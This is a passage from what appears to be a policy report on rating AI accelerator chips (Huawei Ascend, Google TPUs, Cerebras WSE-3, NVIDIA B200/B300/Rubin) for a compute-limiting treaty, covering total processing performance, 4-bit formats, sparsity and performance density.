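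The 910C's rating probably contains the same error. Each die has 24 cube units, each with 4,096 multiply-accumulate circuits. At 1.8 billion cycles per second, a likely speed for this design, a die does 354 trillion operations per second, not 376 trillion. The package would then have a TPP of about 11,300, or 0.71 H100-equivalents.

Huawei's peak figures have needed this kind of scrutiny before. It advertised the 910B, the 910C's predecessor, as 80 trillion operations per second faster at 16 bits than the original 910. CSET could attribute only 75% of that increase to better hardware, and found that the 910B had fewer active cores than the original but an extra vector unit in each.

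### Google

Google mostly rents out its TPUs, so a rival can't buy one and take it apart. The company does publish enough to calculate a rating. Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* lists 2,307 trillion operations per second at 16 bits for the Ironwood chip:

- 2,307 × 16 bits = a TPP of 36,912
- 4,614 × 8 bits = 36,912

The figures are per chip, and each Ironwood chip has two compute dies. Ironwood's rating is within 3% of the B200's, the closest match in the table between chips from different makers.

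For the older v6e, a public table can be misleading without affecting the rating. Google lists 918 trillion operations per second for both 16-bit and 8-bit floating-point numbers, whereas StorageReview's *Google Ironwood TPU* gives 1,836 trillion at 8 bits. The chip probably runs only 8-bit whole numbers at double speed, which would explain the difference. The TPP is 14,688 either way, because the 16-bit rate already gives that value.

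Google's newest generation has one chip for training, the TPU 8t, and one for inference, the TPU 8i. At 4 bits, the 8t does 12,600 trillion operations per second and the 8i does 10,100 trillion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time*, which cites Google's technical description. Google Cloud writes that the 8t's 4-bit format doubles the throughput of its matrix units, which implies 6,300 trillion operations per second at 8 bits. The 8t's TPP is therefore 50,400 in either format.

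The 8i is harder to rate. heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* reports up to 11.6 exaflops (11.6 million trillion operations per second) at 8 bits for a system of 1,152 chips. That is about 10,070 trillion per chip, almost exactly the speed that Tom's Hardware gives for 4 bits. The system total may be labelled with the wrong format, which would make the TPP 40,400. Alternatively, the 8i may run at the same speed in both formats, in which case both reports are right and the TPP is 80,600. This second explanation is hard to dismiss because, according to heise, Google concentrates on 8-bit formats for this chip. A renter could settle this by timing a large 8-bit matrix multiplication. Any result well above 5,050 trillion operations per second per chip would rule out the lower rating.

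Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* lists a TPU 8i Max as "coming soon", with double the compute of the 8i, so its TPP will be about 81,000 or 161,000, depending on the answer.

Google's public specifications also include memory and the links between chips, but not clock speed or die area. An inspector would need more information from Google to calculate Ironwood's peak from its design, using the method applied to the H100 in the last section. Testing a rented chip gives only a lower bound on the peak, and Google decides which chip the renter gets and how fast it runs.

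### Cerebras, and what "one chip" means

Cerebras advertises 125 petaflops for the WSE-3. If this were a dense 16-bit rate, the TPP would be 125,000 × 16 = 2,000,000, or about 126 H100-equivalents on one wafer.

That is implausible. The previous generation ran at about 1.1 billion cycles per second. To reach 125 petaflops at that speed, each of the WSE-3's 900,000 cores would need to do 63 multiply-accumulates per cycle. The cores are far too small for this. Those of the previous generation did four per cycle at 16 bits, and Cerebras doubled this to eight for the WSE-3:

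- 900,000 × 8 × 2 × 1.1 billion = 15,840 trillion operations per second
- 15,840 × 16 bits = a TPP of about 253,000, or 16 H100-equivalents

The advertised figure is about eight times as high, which would make sense if Cerebras assumes that the chip can skip seven of every eight multiplications. Cerebras does not appear to publish a dense rate for the WSE-3, so 16 is an estimate. If each core still did four multiply-accumulates per cycle, the estimate would be 8, while taking the advertised figure at face value gives 126. That range is too wide for a treaty to work with, but Cerebras could narrow it by publishing the dense rate.

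The estimate happens to equal the MIRI draft's cap for unmonitored clusters. Dividing the advertised 125 petaflops by exactly eight would give 15.8 H100-equivalents, just below the cap, and a slightly faster clock would put the wafer above it. A difference of a few percent in clock speed might therefore determine whether an office could keep one Cerebras machine without inspection.

No settled convention defines what counts as one chip. *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues, 2025) lists Ironwood as a "chip", the 910C as a "card" and the Cerebras machine as a "system" in its table of commercial AI processors. Epoch AI points out that NVIDIA announced a Rubin rack as the NVL144, counting dies, and later renamed it the NVL72, counting packages.

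Whether inspectors count a Cerebras wafer as one chip or 84 hardly matters for a cap on total TPP. The wafer consists of 84 identical die-sized areas that the factory leaves joined, and it adds about 16 H100-equivalents to the total either way.

Rating by the die can change whether a chip exceeds a limit on single chips, as the last section showed with the B200. A 36-core 950DT would fall from a TPP of 8,752 to 4,376, below the American upper-tier threshold of 4,800, and a Cerebras wafer would count as 84 chips with a TPP of about 3,000 each.

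A workable definition of a chip would be the smallest unit that an owner can remove and use elsewhere without opening a package or cutting silicon. For NVIDIA, Huawei and Google this is the package, and for Cerebras it is the whole wafer. The definition also suits a register, because an inspector can put a serial number on each unit and find it again.

### Rated speed and delivered speed

In the best-known test of a Huawei chip's rating, DeepSeek researchers found that the 910C reaches 60% of an H100's inference speed, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100*. By TPP it should reach 76%. If both figures are right, the 910C delivers about 79% as much inference speed per unit of TPP as the H100. Leaving the vector units out of the 910C's rating raises that to about 84%.

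Repetition has made the 60% figure seem more certain than it was originally. The article names no paper, model or number format, and a different model or format could easily change the result. McGuire cites the figure once as the 910C performing 60% as well as the H100 and once as the H100 being 60% better, which would put the 910C at 62.5% of the H100's performance. He also uses it to support a claim about training, although the original report was about inference.

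For training, the evidence against Huawei's chips is more about reliability than speed, and high utilisation is no use if a run can't finish. Epoch AI reports that Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train its R2 model on Ascend chips, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to NVIDIA.

The few published utilisation figures for training don't support a ranking of makers. In 2025 Huawei reported 30% for Pangu Ultra MoE, a model that uses only some of its parameters for each piece of text, on about 6,000 Ascend chips. It reported more than 50% for Pangu Ultra, which uses all its parameters each time, on 8,192 chips. Meta reported 38% to 43% in 2024 for its largest Llama 3 model, on up to 16,384 H100s. Google reported 46% for PaLM in 2022, but on a TPU three generations older than Ironwood. Huawei's two results differ from each other more than either differs from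 Meta's, so the kind of model seems to matter at least as much as the kind of chip. Companies are also more likely to publish results from runs that went well.

TPP can also understate a chip's performance. NVIDIA projects that a Rubin server will produce up to ten times as many tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) as a B200 server with the same number of chips, but Rubin's TPP is only 3.9 times as high. The projection uses sparse 4-bit arithmetic for Rubin and dense for the B200, but that raises the ratio of peak speeds only to 5.6. Rubin also has about three times the memory bandwidth, which probably accounts for much of the remaining difference. For training, NVIDIA projects that a quarter as many Rubins will do the same job, which is close to what the TPP ratio implies. Google Cloud claims that Ironwood has four times the performance per chip of the v6e, but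 its TPP is only 2.5 times as high.

These are sales claims, and a maker can choose the workload on which its new product does best. Some claims only restate peak rates. Huawei advertised its 28-core 950PR card as 2.87 times as fast as NVIDIA's H20. That is the ratio of the two chips' dense 16-bit rates, 425 and 148 trillion operations per second, although Tom's Hardware reported it next to the card's 4-bit speed. The ratio of their TPPs is also 2.87, so the claim adds no information to the rating.

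### Why software should stay out of the rating

CANN, Huawei's software for programming Ascend chips, is much less mature than NVIDIA's CUDA, and this probably explains part of the gap between the chips' rated and delivered speed. Rating chips by delivered speed would reward slow software, as explained in the last section, but a party that relies on Huawei chips could still ask for a fixed reduction in their rating.

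However, software can change a chip's measured performance by more than the discount. Epoch AI cites a test in which one NVIDIA rack system produced 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one program for running models and 9,228 with another. That almost fivefold difference on the same hardware is much larger than the 910C's apparent shortfall of about a fifth against the H100.

Suppose a treaty counted each 910C as 0.60 H100-equivalents instead of 0.76, and a party filled a limit of 76,000 H100-equivalents with about 127,000 of them. If CANN then caught up with CUDA, those chips would be equivalent to about 96,000 H100s. The party would be 27% over the limit without buying more, and inspectors would find no new chips. CANN could well catch up, because Huawei has released much of it as open-source software, and Epoch expects Chinese developers who are short of chips to have a strong incentive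 to improve it.

The rating is unfair to Huawei's customers, but this unfairness is smaller than several errors that better data would remove, such as the factor of two for the TPU 8i or the factor of eight for Cerebras. Negotiators could compensate China for weaker software by agreeing on a higher limit. Everyone could see the size of that concession, and the parties could let it expire.

Estimates of how long a forbidden run would take do need to account for software, because it affects utilisation. For 10,000 910Cs, a run of 10^24 operations takes about 5.1 days at 30% utilisation and 3.1 days at 50%. Inspectors deciding how often to visit should plan for the shorter time, even if the owner has never reached 50%.

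## Choosing rules for low-precision formats and sparsity

TPP multiplies a chip's speed by bit length, so it counts an 8-bit operation as half of a 16-bit one and a 4-bit operation as a quarter. This is fair only if halving the bits doubles the chip's speed; otherwise the rating depends on which format the rater picks. Halving the bits must also halve what each operation contributes to the finished model, or chips with equal ratings will not be equally useful. Most chips before the B300 met the speed condition, but the usefulness condition fails badly. In training experiments from 2025 and 2026, a 4-bit operation was probably worth well over half of a 16-bit one.

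### Chips whose speed does not simply double

On the H100 and B200, speed doubles each time the bits halve, so 16-bit and shorter formats all give the same TPP. On the B300 and Rubin the rating depends on which formats the treaty admits:

| Chip | TPP, 16-bit only | TPP, 16-bit and 8-bit | TPP, all formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,840 | 15,840 | 15,840 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 36,000 |
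| B300 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 54,000 |
| Rubin | 64,000 | 140,000 | 140,000 |

The B300 gained speed over the B200 only at 4 bits. NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports that 4-bit arithmetic runs six times as fast as 16-bit on the B300's generation and four times as fast on the B200's. Rubin's speed jumps between 16 and 8 bits, by a factor of 4.4. A treaty that left out 4-bit formats would therefore lower the B300's rating by a third and leave Rubin's unchanged.

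Under the MIRI draft's cap of 16 H100-equivalents, an owner could keep four B300s outside a monitored facility if 4-bit speeds count and seven if they don't. The limit for Rubin is one chip if 8-bit speeds count and three if only 16-bit speeds do.

### Numbers that share a scaling factor

A 4-bit number has only 16 possible codes. The most common layout has one sign bit, two exponent bits and one fraction bit, and its codes stand for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 and their negatives. The numbers in a neural network vary far more than that, so software divides them into small blocks and stores a scaling factor with each block.

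Two 4-bit formats in which blocks of numbers share a scale factor, MXFP4 and NVFP4, are in wide use. In MXFP4, an open industry standard, 32 numbers share an 8-bit factor that must be a power of two. In NVIDIA's NVFP4, 16 numbers share an 8-bit factor that can also take values between powers of two, and the whole matrix has one further factor. The largest value a 4-bit number can take in either format is 6, so if the largest number in a block is 11, the ideal factor is 11 / 6, or about 1.83. MXFP4 has to round this up to 2, so it stores the 11 as 6 × 2 = 12. NVFP4 can use 1.875, so it stores the 11 as 6 × 1.875 = 11.25.

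These scaling factors make the TPP definition ambiguous. The American rule uses the largest bit length among the inputs to the multiplication. The natural reading is 4, because the chip multiplies the 4-bit numbers first and applies the factors to the partial sums. But with its share of the scaling factor, an NVFP4 number takes up 4.5 bits and an MXFP4 number 4.25. Someone could argue for using 4.5, which would raise the B300's TPP from 54,000 to 60,750, or even 8, the length of the factor itself, which would double it to 108,000. A treaty should state that bit length means the length of the individual numbers, excluding the scaling factor.

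Huawei has developed its own 4-bit format, HiFloat4 (HiF4), in which 64 numbers share 32 bits of scaling information arranged in three levels, so it also comes to 4.5 bits per number. In *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs*, Taghian, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained three models with HiF4, NVFP4 and MXFP4. HiF4 and NVFP4 ended within 0.14 percentage points of each other on every model, too small a difference to separate from chance, and MXFP4 did somewhat worse. The researchers work for Huawei but found no clear advantage for its format over NVIDIA's, so the result is fairly good evidence that a treaty can treat the two alike. They also wrote that no Ascend chip could yet run HiF4 or MXFP4 directly. That seems inconsistent with the 4-bit speeds Huawei lists for the 950, so inspectors should ask which format those speeds refer to.

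Whether a format is an integer or a floating-point one should not matter either. The values in the common 4-bit layout are unevenly spaced, and this causes a bias. Every number between 1.75 and 2.5 rounds to 2, but the middle of that range is 2.125, so rounding shrinks numbers there by 0.125 on average. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Shrinkage Bias in LLM FP4 Pretraining*, show that such errors build up from layer to layer. When the team, from the Chinese company Ant Group, trained a model with 124 billion parameters on evenly spaced values instead, its shortfall against 16-bit training fell from 1.73% to 1.39%. (The two runs also differed in how much of the data they transformed to spread out extreme values, so spacing may not explain the whole improvement.)

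A maker can describe an evenly spaced 4-bit grid as an integer format, INT4, or as a floating-point format with one exponent bit and two digit bits. HiF4 uses the same grid. If a treaty counted only "floating-point" operations, a maker could exclude its fastest circuits by labeling the format as integer.

### Storing in 4 bits and computing in 8

When a multiplication's two inputs differ in length, the American rule counts the longer one, which tends to overrate a chip with special circuits for such multiplications. Suppose a chip does 1,000 trillion operations per second when both inputs have 8 bits, and 2,000 trillion when one has 8 and the other 4. Its TPP is 8,000 in the first case and 16,000 in the second, although the faster operation needs a smaller multiplier. The error is on the cautious side, whereas counting the shorter input would let a maker halve a chip's rating by using fewer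 bits for one input.

More often, developers store numbers in 4 bits and convert them to longer formats before multiplying. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its model, describes a late stage of training in which software rounds many of the parameters to 4 bits and then converts them to 8 bits for the arithmetic. *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method on chips of the H100's generation, which have no 4-bit multipliers. The chips stored intermediate results and sent them to one another in 4 bits, but multiplied in longer formats. For a model with 671 billion parameters, throughput rose by 12.5%, from 1,157 to 1,302 tokens per second per chip.

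Any rating based on arithmetic counts these as 8-bit operations, and the H100's TPP stays at 15,840. So if a developer states only that it trained a model "in FP4", an inspector can't tell how to count the run.

### Training at 8 and 4 bits

Developers now treat 8-bit training as normal. DeepSeek-V3 was an early frontier model trained this way, and in its first long test of 4-bit training, NVIDIA compared the model with an 8-bit one rather than a 16-bit one. The 4-bit model scored 62.58% on a broad knowledge benchmark and the 8-bit model 62.62%, but the 4-bit model was about three points worse at coding.

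Results at 4 bits vary more. Researchers usually report the gap in loss (the prediction error that training reduces) between a 4-bit run and one in a longer format. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) compares methods on two models over a trillion tokens each. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes the largest public 4-bit run. *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from the chipmaker AMD, measures how many extra steps a 4-bit run needs. *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (Kim, Saha and colleagues, 2026) uses training runs of many small models to find how the gap changes with model size.

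| Source | Parameters | Tokens | Format | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 0.43 billion | 12.8 billion | NVFP4 | 1.07% |
| Wang and colleagues | 20 billion | 2.1 billion | MXFP4 | 0.2% |
| Taghian and colleagues | 8 billion | 50 billion | HiF4, NVFP4, MXFP4 | 0.85%, 0.99%, 1.44% |
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 8 billion | 1 trillion | NVFP4, MXFP4 | 1.5%, 2.5% |
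| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 trillion | NVFP4 | under 1.2% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 30 billion (3 billion active) | 1 trillion | NVFP4 | under 0.81% |
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 billion | 10 trillion | NVFP4 | just over 1.5%, against 8-bit |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550 billion (55 billion active) | 20 trillion | NVFP4 | under 0.4% on average |

The long runs deserve more weight than the short ones. Agrusa and colleagues found that the ranking of methods did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and that weaker methods often looked better at first. One of their runs, which used 4 bits in every converted layer, went past 300 billion tokens before it broke down.

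Nemotron 3 Ultra is the most relevant case for a treaty because of its size. By the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, it took about 6.6 × 10^24 operations, more than six times the level at which the MIRI draft bans training. But its gap of 0.4% is probably too low, because NVIDIA didn't compare it with a model trained in 16 bits from the start. Instead, at three points in the run, NVIDIA switched a copy of the model to 16 bits and trained the copy on another 74 billion tokens for comparison. The run also became unstable at one stage, but 4-bit arithmetic was probably not the cause, because switching to 16 bits didn't fix the problem.

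None of the long runs was entirely 4-bit. NVIDIA keeps about 15% of the network, mostly the last layers, in a higher-precision format, because training fails otherwise. If those layers account for 15% of the operations and nothing else takes time, 4-bit arithmetic makes training 2.8 times as fast as 16-bit on a B200, rather than four times, and 3.4 times as fast on a B300, rather than six. The B300 then trains about 24% faster than the B200, although its TPP is 50% higher.

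### What a 4-bit operation is worth

Wang and colleagues needed 5% more operations to reach the same loss in 4-bit as in 16-bit, which makes each 4-bit operation worth about 0.95 of a 16-bit one. If it were worth only a quarter, they would have needed four times as many. Without their method for steadying parameters that flip back and forth between two rounded values, they needed 20% more, for a value of 0.83. They tested the model only every 768 steps, and the 5% is exactly one interval, so the true figure could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 10%. Their run was also very short.

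For longer runs, a loss gap has to be converted into operations. In NVIDIA's 2025 test, the MXFP4 model was a percentage point behind the NVFP4 model and caught up after 36% more tokens. If every percentage point costs another 36%, the gaps in the table convert as follows:

- 0.4% (Nemotron 3 Ultra): 13% more operations, a value of 0.88
- 1.2% (8 billion parameters, 2026 method): 45% more, a value of 0.69
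- 1.5% (8 billion parameters, 2025 method): 59% more, a value of 0.63

This is a rough conversion from a single model, but it would have to be very wrong to bring the value down to 0.25.

The value may not be the same at every scale. *Quartet* (2025), an earlier study, treats low precision as a discount on the number of parameters and the amount of data, which more of either can make up for. By its estimate, 4 bits might have been the best choice for models like Llama 3. Kim and colleagues add an error that nothing makes up for:

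loss = (A × (r × N)^−α + B × (s × D)^−β)^γ + e + E

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, and r and s are the discounts for low precision. E is the loss that no model can avoid, and A, B, α, β and γ are fitted constants. If e is zero, a low-precision operation is worth about r × s, because the number of operations grows with N × D. If e is positive, the gap stops closing at some point, so a developer with a large enough budget would choose longer formats, and a 4-bit operation would be worth less in large runs than in small ones.

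Kim and colleagues' equation predicts the loss of their test models better than earlier equations do, but their largest run took about 2 × 10^20 operations, a five-thousandth of the draft's ban threshold. Zhao and colleagues, also working from small models, found the opposite trend, in which the gap shrinks as runs get larger. The small gap for Nemotron 3 Ultra fits Zhao and colleagues' result better, though the way NVIDIA measured it makes this evidence uncertain.

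Chips with the same total TPP can differ greatly in usefulness. Seven B200s have about the same total TPP as 16 H100s and do about the same work at 16 or 8 bits. But the B200s can also do 63,000 trillion operations per second at 4 bits, twice the H100s' best speed at 8 bits. Even if a 4-bit operation is worth only 0.7 of an 8-bit one, the B200s' owner gets roughly 40% more useful compute from the same allowance, before subtracting for the layers that have to stay in longer formats. TPP therefore favours whoever has the newest chips, which at present means American companies. Owners of the 910C don't get this advantage because it can't do 4-bit arithmetic.

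### How the draft treaty counts operations

The MIRI draft limits chips by TPP, but it counts the operations in a training run differently. A run's total is the number of operations in the format used or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. The draft does not define "equivalent". If it means weighting by bit length, a 32-bit operation counts as two, and every operation at 16 bits or below counts as one.

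Without the second half of this rule, a developer could carry out 4 × 10^24 operations at 4 bits, more than DeepSeek-V3 took, and declare only 10^24. If each 4-bit operation is equivalent to 0.7 of a 16-bit operation, that run is equivalent to 2.8 × 10^24 operations at 16 bits. Counting each short operation in full is therefore much closer to the experimental results than counting a quarter. It is also practical because an inspector does not need to know which short format a run used, which an external module may be unable to detect.

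The trouble comes from using both rules in one treaty. TPP counts a 4-bit operation as a quarter when it rates the chip, and the other rule counts the same operation as one when the chip performs it. A cluster at the cap therefore reaches the ban sooner the shorter its numbers are. At 50% utilisation, and for chips like the B200 whose speed doubles at each step, 16 H100-equivalents take:

| Format | Operations per second at peak | Time to 10^22 | Time to 10^24 |
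|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1.58 × 10^16 | 14.6 days | 4 years |
| 8-bit | 3.17 × 10^16 | 7.3 days | 2 years |
| 4-bit | 6.34 × 10^16 | 3.7 days | 1 year |

Scher and colleagues had the middle row in mind. Their estimate of a week for 10^22 operations assumes 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation, which happens to give the same 7.3 days as 16-bit arithmetic at full speed. With 4-bit training, the cap no longer deters secret training runs as they intended, because a run that takes four years is hardly worth starting but some developers would wait one year.

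The two rules also give developers opposite incentives. A developer close to the limit on operations would choose 16 bits, since every operation counts the same and a 16-bit one achieves more. A developer close to the limit on chips would choose 4 bits. An inspector estimating the largest run a facility could have carried out must not divide its TPP by 16, because for 10,000 B200s that gives 2.25 × 10^19 operations per second, while the chips can do 9 × 10^19 at 4 bits.

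### Three possible repairs

A treaty could list the formats that count and ignore the rest. Reuther and colleagues already do something similar for convenience, usually plotting each chip's speed in 8-bit integers or 16-bit floating point, whichever suits the chip. A list is easy to write but gives makers a reason to move circuits into unlisted formats. They can do so quickly, as NVIDIA's changes to the B300 showed. If a treaty uses a list, new formats should count in full until the parties agree otherwise.

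A treaty could set a separate limit for each format. A cluster might be limited to 15,840 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, 31,680 trillion at 8 bits and 45,000 trillion at 4 bits. Nobody would have to decide how many 4-bit operations equal one 16-bit operation when rating a chip. But an owner could fill each limit with different chips. Three B300s nearly use up the 4-bit limit and leave room for twelve 910Cs under the other two. If the B300s work at 4 bits and the 910Cs at 8, and a 4-bit operation is worth 0.7, the cluster does almost 50% more useful work than 16 H100s.

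The parties could agree on **fixed weights** for operations in each format and rate each chip by its highest weighted speed. The last column below uses weights of 1 for 16-bit and 8-bit operations and 0.7 for 4-bit ones. One H100 is then rated at 1,979 trillion weighted operations per second.

| Chip | H100-equivalents by TPP, 16-bit only | By TPP, all formats | By fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
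| NVIDIA B200 | 2.27 | 2.27 | 3.18 |
| NVIDIA B300 | 2.27 | 3.41 | 4.78 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 4.04 | 8.84 | 12.4 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT, 36 cores | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Google Ironwood | 2.33 | 2.33 | 2.33 |

Fixed weights look like the best of the three. If the treaty applied the same weights to training runs, 16 H100-equivalents at 50% utilisation would need two years to reach 10^24 operations in their best format, whichever that was. If it kept counting every low-precision operation in full, a 4-bit run would take 1.4 years, which is still more than a year.

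The weights would be hard to negotiate, however. The B200, the B300 and Rubin all gain 40% in the last column, so the United States would have to accept a higher count for its companies' newest chips. China would care how the treaty counts integer formats, because the 910C's 0.76 in the last column depends on INT8, its only 8-bit format. Researchers have trained models with INT8, but the large 8-bit training runs use floating point. If the parties gave INT8 no weight for training, the 910C would fall to 0.38.

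No single weight is right for every use, either. 4-bit numbers do better than in the experiments above for running finished models and for the stage of training in which a model learns from its own answers, because the chip doesn't have to compute corrections to the parameters in 4 bits. DeepSeek-V4 uses 4-bit parameters directly when it generates those answers. A weight of 0.7 is therefore more likely to be too low than too high for a company that does mostly these kinds of computation. The register should list each chip's dense speed in every format, so that the parties can change a weight without inspecting the chips again.

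### Multiplications by zero

Multiplying by zero adds nothing to a sum, so a chip that skips these multiplications finishes sooner. The time saved depends on which zeros it can skip.

For sparse arithmetic, NVIDIA's tensor cores require at least two zeros in every group of four neighbouring parameters. The chip stores the other two parameters along with their positions, picks out the matching two values from the other matrix, and does two multiplications instead of four. NVIDIA counts all four, which is why its sparse rates are double the dense ones.

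Ordinary models do not have this pattern of at least two zeros in every group of four parameters. Even if half of a model's parameters were zero, in random places, an average of 5 groups in 16 would have fewer than two zeros. Developers have to create the pattern by setting parameters to zero, usually after training, and then train the model further to recover the lost accuracy. During training itself, the chip also needs each matrix with its rows and columns swapped, and the swapped matrix usually doesn't have the pattern. The doubled speed is therefore of little use for the large training runs that would be a treaty's main target.

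Cerebras's wafer can skip zeros wherever they occur. In the ideal case:

sparse speed = dense speed ÷ share of parameters that are not zero

The speed doubles when half of the parameters are zero and rises eightfold when seven-eighths are zero, which Cerebras's advertised speed seems to assume. The formula has no upper limit. At 99% zeros it gives a factor of 100, although the real gain would be smaller because some cores would run out of work before others. A sparse rating for this chip would therefore depend on how many zeros the model is assumed to have.

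Rubin is a harder case because its 4-bit "inference" speed can't come from the two-in-four pattern. That pattern would double the dense speed, but the inference speed is only 1.43 times the dense speed. NVIDIA associates the increase with adaptive compression, which works in hardware while the model runs. If this works on ordinary models without special preparation, the higher speed is closer to real capacity than the older sparse figures were. Counting the higher speed would raise Rubin's rating from 8.84 to 12.6 H100-equivalents.

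With a dense-only rule, the parties would not have to settle any of this. They could define the dense rate as the highest speed at which a chip multiplies matrices of random nonzero numbers. Such matrices contain nothing to skip and very little to compress, so the definition also covers skipping and compression methods that nobody has invented yet. For Rubin, the dense rate would somewhat understate the chip's speed at running models and be about right for training them.

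The rule would seriously under-count compute on Cerebras chips if developers learned to train good models with most parameters at zero. One WSE-3 and 16 H100s have roughly the same dense rating. With seven-eighths of the parameters at zero, the WSE-3 could ideally run eight times as fast, whereas the H100s could at most double their speed, and only if the zeros fitted the pattern. None of the large 4-bit runs described above depended on this kind of sparsity. Nemotron 3 Ultra uses only a tenth of its parameters for each token, but it skips whole blocks of them, which saves work on every maker's chips and needs no special rule.

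A treaty would also have to specify whether skipped multiplications count towards a training run. If they don't, a WSE-3 at 50% utilisation takes four years to reach 10^24 operations, however sparse the model is. If inspectors instead calculate the total from the model's size, including zeros, the same chip reaches 10^24 in six months when training a model with seven-eighths of its parameters at zero. Counting the zeros is safer while nobody knows how well sparse training works at this scale, because it removes the incentive to find out in secret.

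### The WSE-3 and the limit of 16

Whether a single WSE-3 exceeds the MIRI draft's cap depends on choices that have nothing to do with what its owner does with it:

| How the rater treats the WSE-3 | H100-equivalents | Monitored? |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, four multiply-accumulates per core per cycle | 8 | no |
| Dense, eight per cycle, with fixed weights instead of TPP | 8 | no |
| One-eighth of the advertised speed | 15.8 | no |
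| Dense, eight per cycle, 1.1 billion cycles per second | 16.0 | no, exactly at the limit |
| Dense, eight per cycle, 1.15 billion cycles per second | 16.7 | yes |
| Half of the multiplications skipped | 32 | yes |
| Advertised speed | 126 | yes |

The fixed-weights row is low because the H100 is counted at its full 8-bit speed, while Cerebras's 8-bit speed is unknown. If the wafer also runs twice as fast at 8 bits, the row's figure returns to 16.

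A dense-only rule removes the last two rows but leaves the others. The parties could also move the limit away from the WSE-3's estimated value. H100s usually come in servers of eight, so a limit of 20 would still let their owners keep at most two servers, and one WSE-3 would be clearly exempt by the TPP estimate. A limit of 12 would clearly cover the WSE-3, but H100 owners could keep only one server.

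## Deciding whether chip area and memory bandwidth belong in the rating

TPP gives NVIDIA's H100 and H200 the same rating, although the H200 has 43% more memory bandwidth. It also doesn't measure how much silicon a chip needs to reach its speed. American export rules now cover these properties with additional measures, using performance density since 2023 and memory bandwidth since January 2026. Performance density would add almost nothing to a treaty that counts every chip. Memory bandwidth is important and TPP misses it, but it probably belongs in a separate limit rather than in the rating.

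### Which area counts

Performance density is TPP divided by the "applicable die area" in square millimetres. This area includes only logic dies, which compute rather than store data, and only those with non-planar transistors. In a non-planar transistor, current flows through a raised fin or similar structure instead of the flat layer at the silicon's surface used in older, planar transistors, so the transistor can be smaller without leaking too much current.

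Exporters asked how to measure the area, and the Bureau of Industry and Security answered in its guidance:

- The whole logic die counts, including any SRAM on it. SRAM is fast memory that designers build from the same transistors as the arithmetic circuits.
- High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory dies beside the processor, doesn't count.
- Chiplets, which are small dies that work together in one package, count if their transistors are non-planar.
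- If a maker stacks logic dies on top of each other, every level counts.

Counting the area of every stacked die, instead of only the compute dies, can cut a chip's density by more than half. AMD's MI325X has eight compute dies of about 115 square millimetres each, on top of four larger dies of about 370 square millimetres each that handle memory and communication. Its TPP is about 20,900, so its density is 8.7 with both levels counted and 22.7 with the compute dies alone.

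### Why the Bureau added density

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that without the density test, a buyer could collect many small data-centre chips that each stayed under the TPP limit but together matched the restricted ones. If a maker split the H100's circuits across four chips, each would have a TPP of 3,960, below the upper-tier limit of 4,800. But each would also have the H100's density of 19.5, far above the density limit of 5.92, so it would still be in the upper tier.

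The density test applies only to chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more. If the maker used ten chips instead of four, each would have a TPP of 1,584 and fall outside both tiers, whatever its density. The Bureau may have assumed that linking so many small chips would cost too much.

*All In* (Goujon and Kleinhans, 2023) points out that the density limit of 5.92 is just below the A100's density of 6.04. The NVIDIA chip's TPP of 4,992 is also just above the TPP limit of 4,800. Together, the two limits cover the A100 and smaller chips of the same density, down to a TPP of 1,600. They also put Google's TPU v4 in the upper tier because its density is 7.81, although its TPP is only 4,400.

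The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024), which represents American chipmakers, objected to this treatment of chips with a TPP below 4,800. It argued that the Bureau evidently considers such chips less powerful, because the Bureau already exempts those not meant for data centres. The association saw no security reason to deny the dense ones the quicker procedure, in which an exporter only notifies the Bureau. It also warned that controls on weaker chips enlarge the market for foreign competitors, who can then invest more.

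The first argument works for a single chip, but data centre operators buy thousands. The Bureau's case has a gap too, because many small chips can replace a few large ones only if the links between them are fast enough. The same 2023 rule removed the limit on interconnect speed, as CSET notes, after NVIDIA had designed chips to fit under it. A dense chip is therefore in the same tier whether its links are slow or fast.

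### What density measures

The table gives densities for chips from several makers. The figures for the V100, A100, MI250, BR100 and the two TPUs come from Goujon and Kleinhans, and the areas of these chips were calculated backwards from their results. Manufacturing processes are usually named in nanometres, and a smaller number means smaller transistors.

| Chip | Process | TPP | Counted area (mm²) | Density |
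|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA V100 | 12 nm | 2,000 | 815 | 2.45 |
| NVIDIA A100 | 7 nm | 4,992 | 826 | 6.04 |
| NVIDIA H100 | 5 nm class | 15,840 | 814 | 19.5 |
| NVIDIA H20 | 5 nm class | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 |
| Google TPU v3 | 16 nm | 1,968 | 647 | 3.04 |
| Google TPU v4 | 7 nm | 4,400 | 563 | 7.81 |
| AMD MI250 | 6 nm | 5,792 | 1,540 | 3.76 |
| Biren BR100 | 7 nm | 16,384 | 1,074 | 15.26 |
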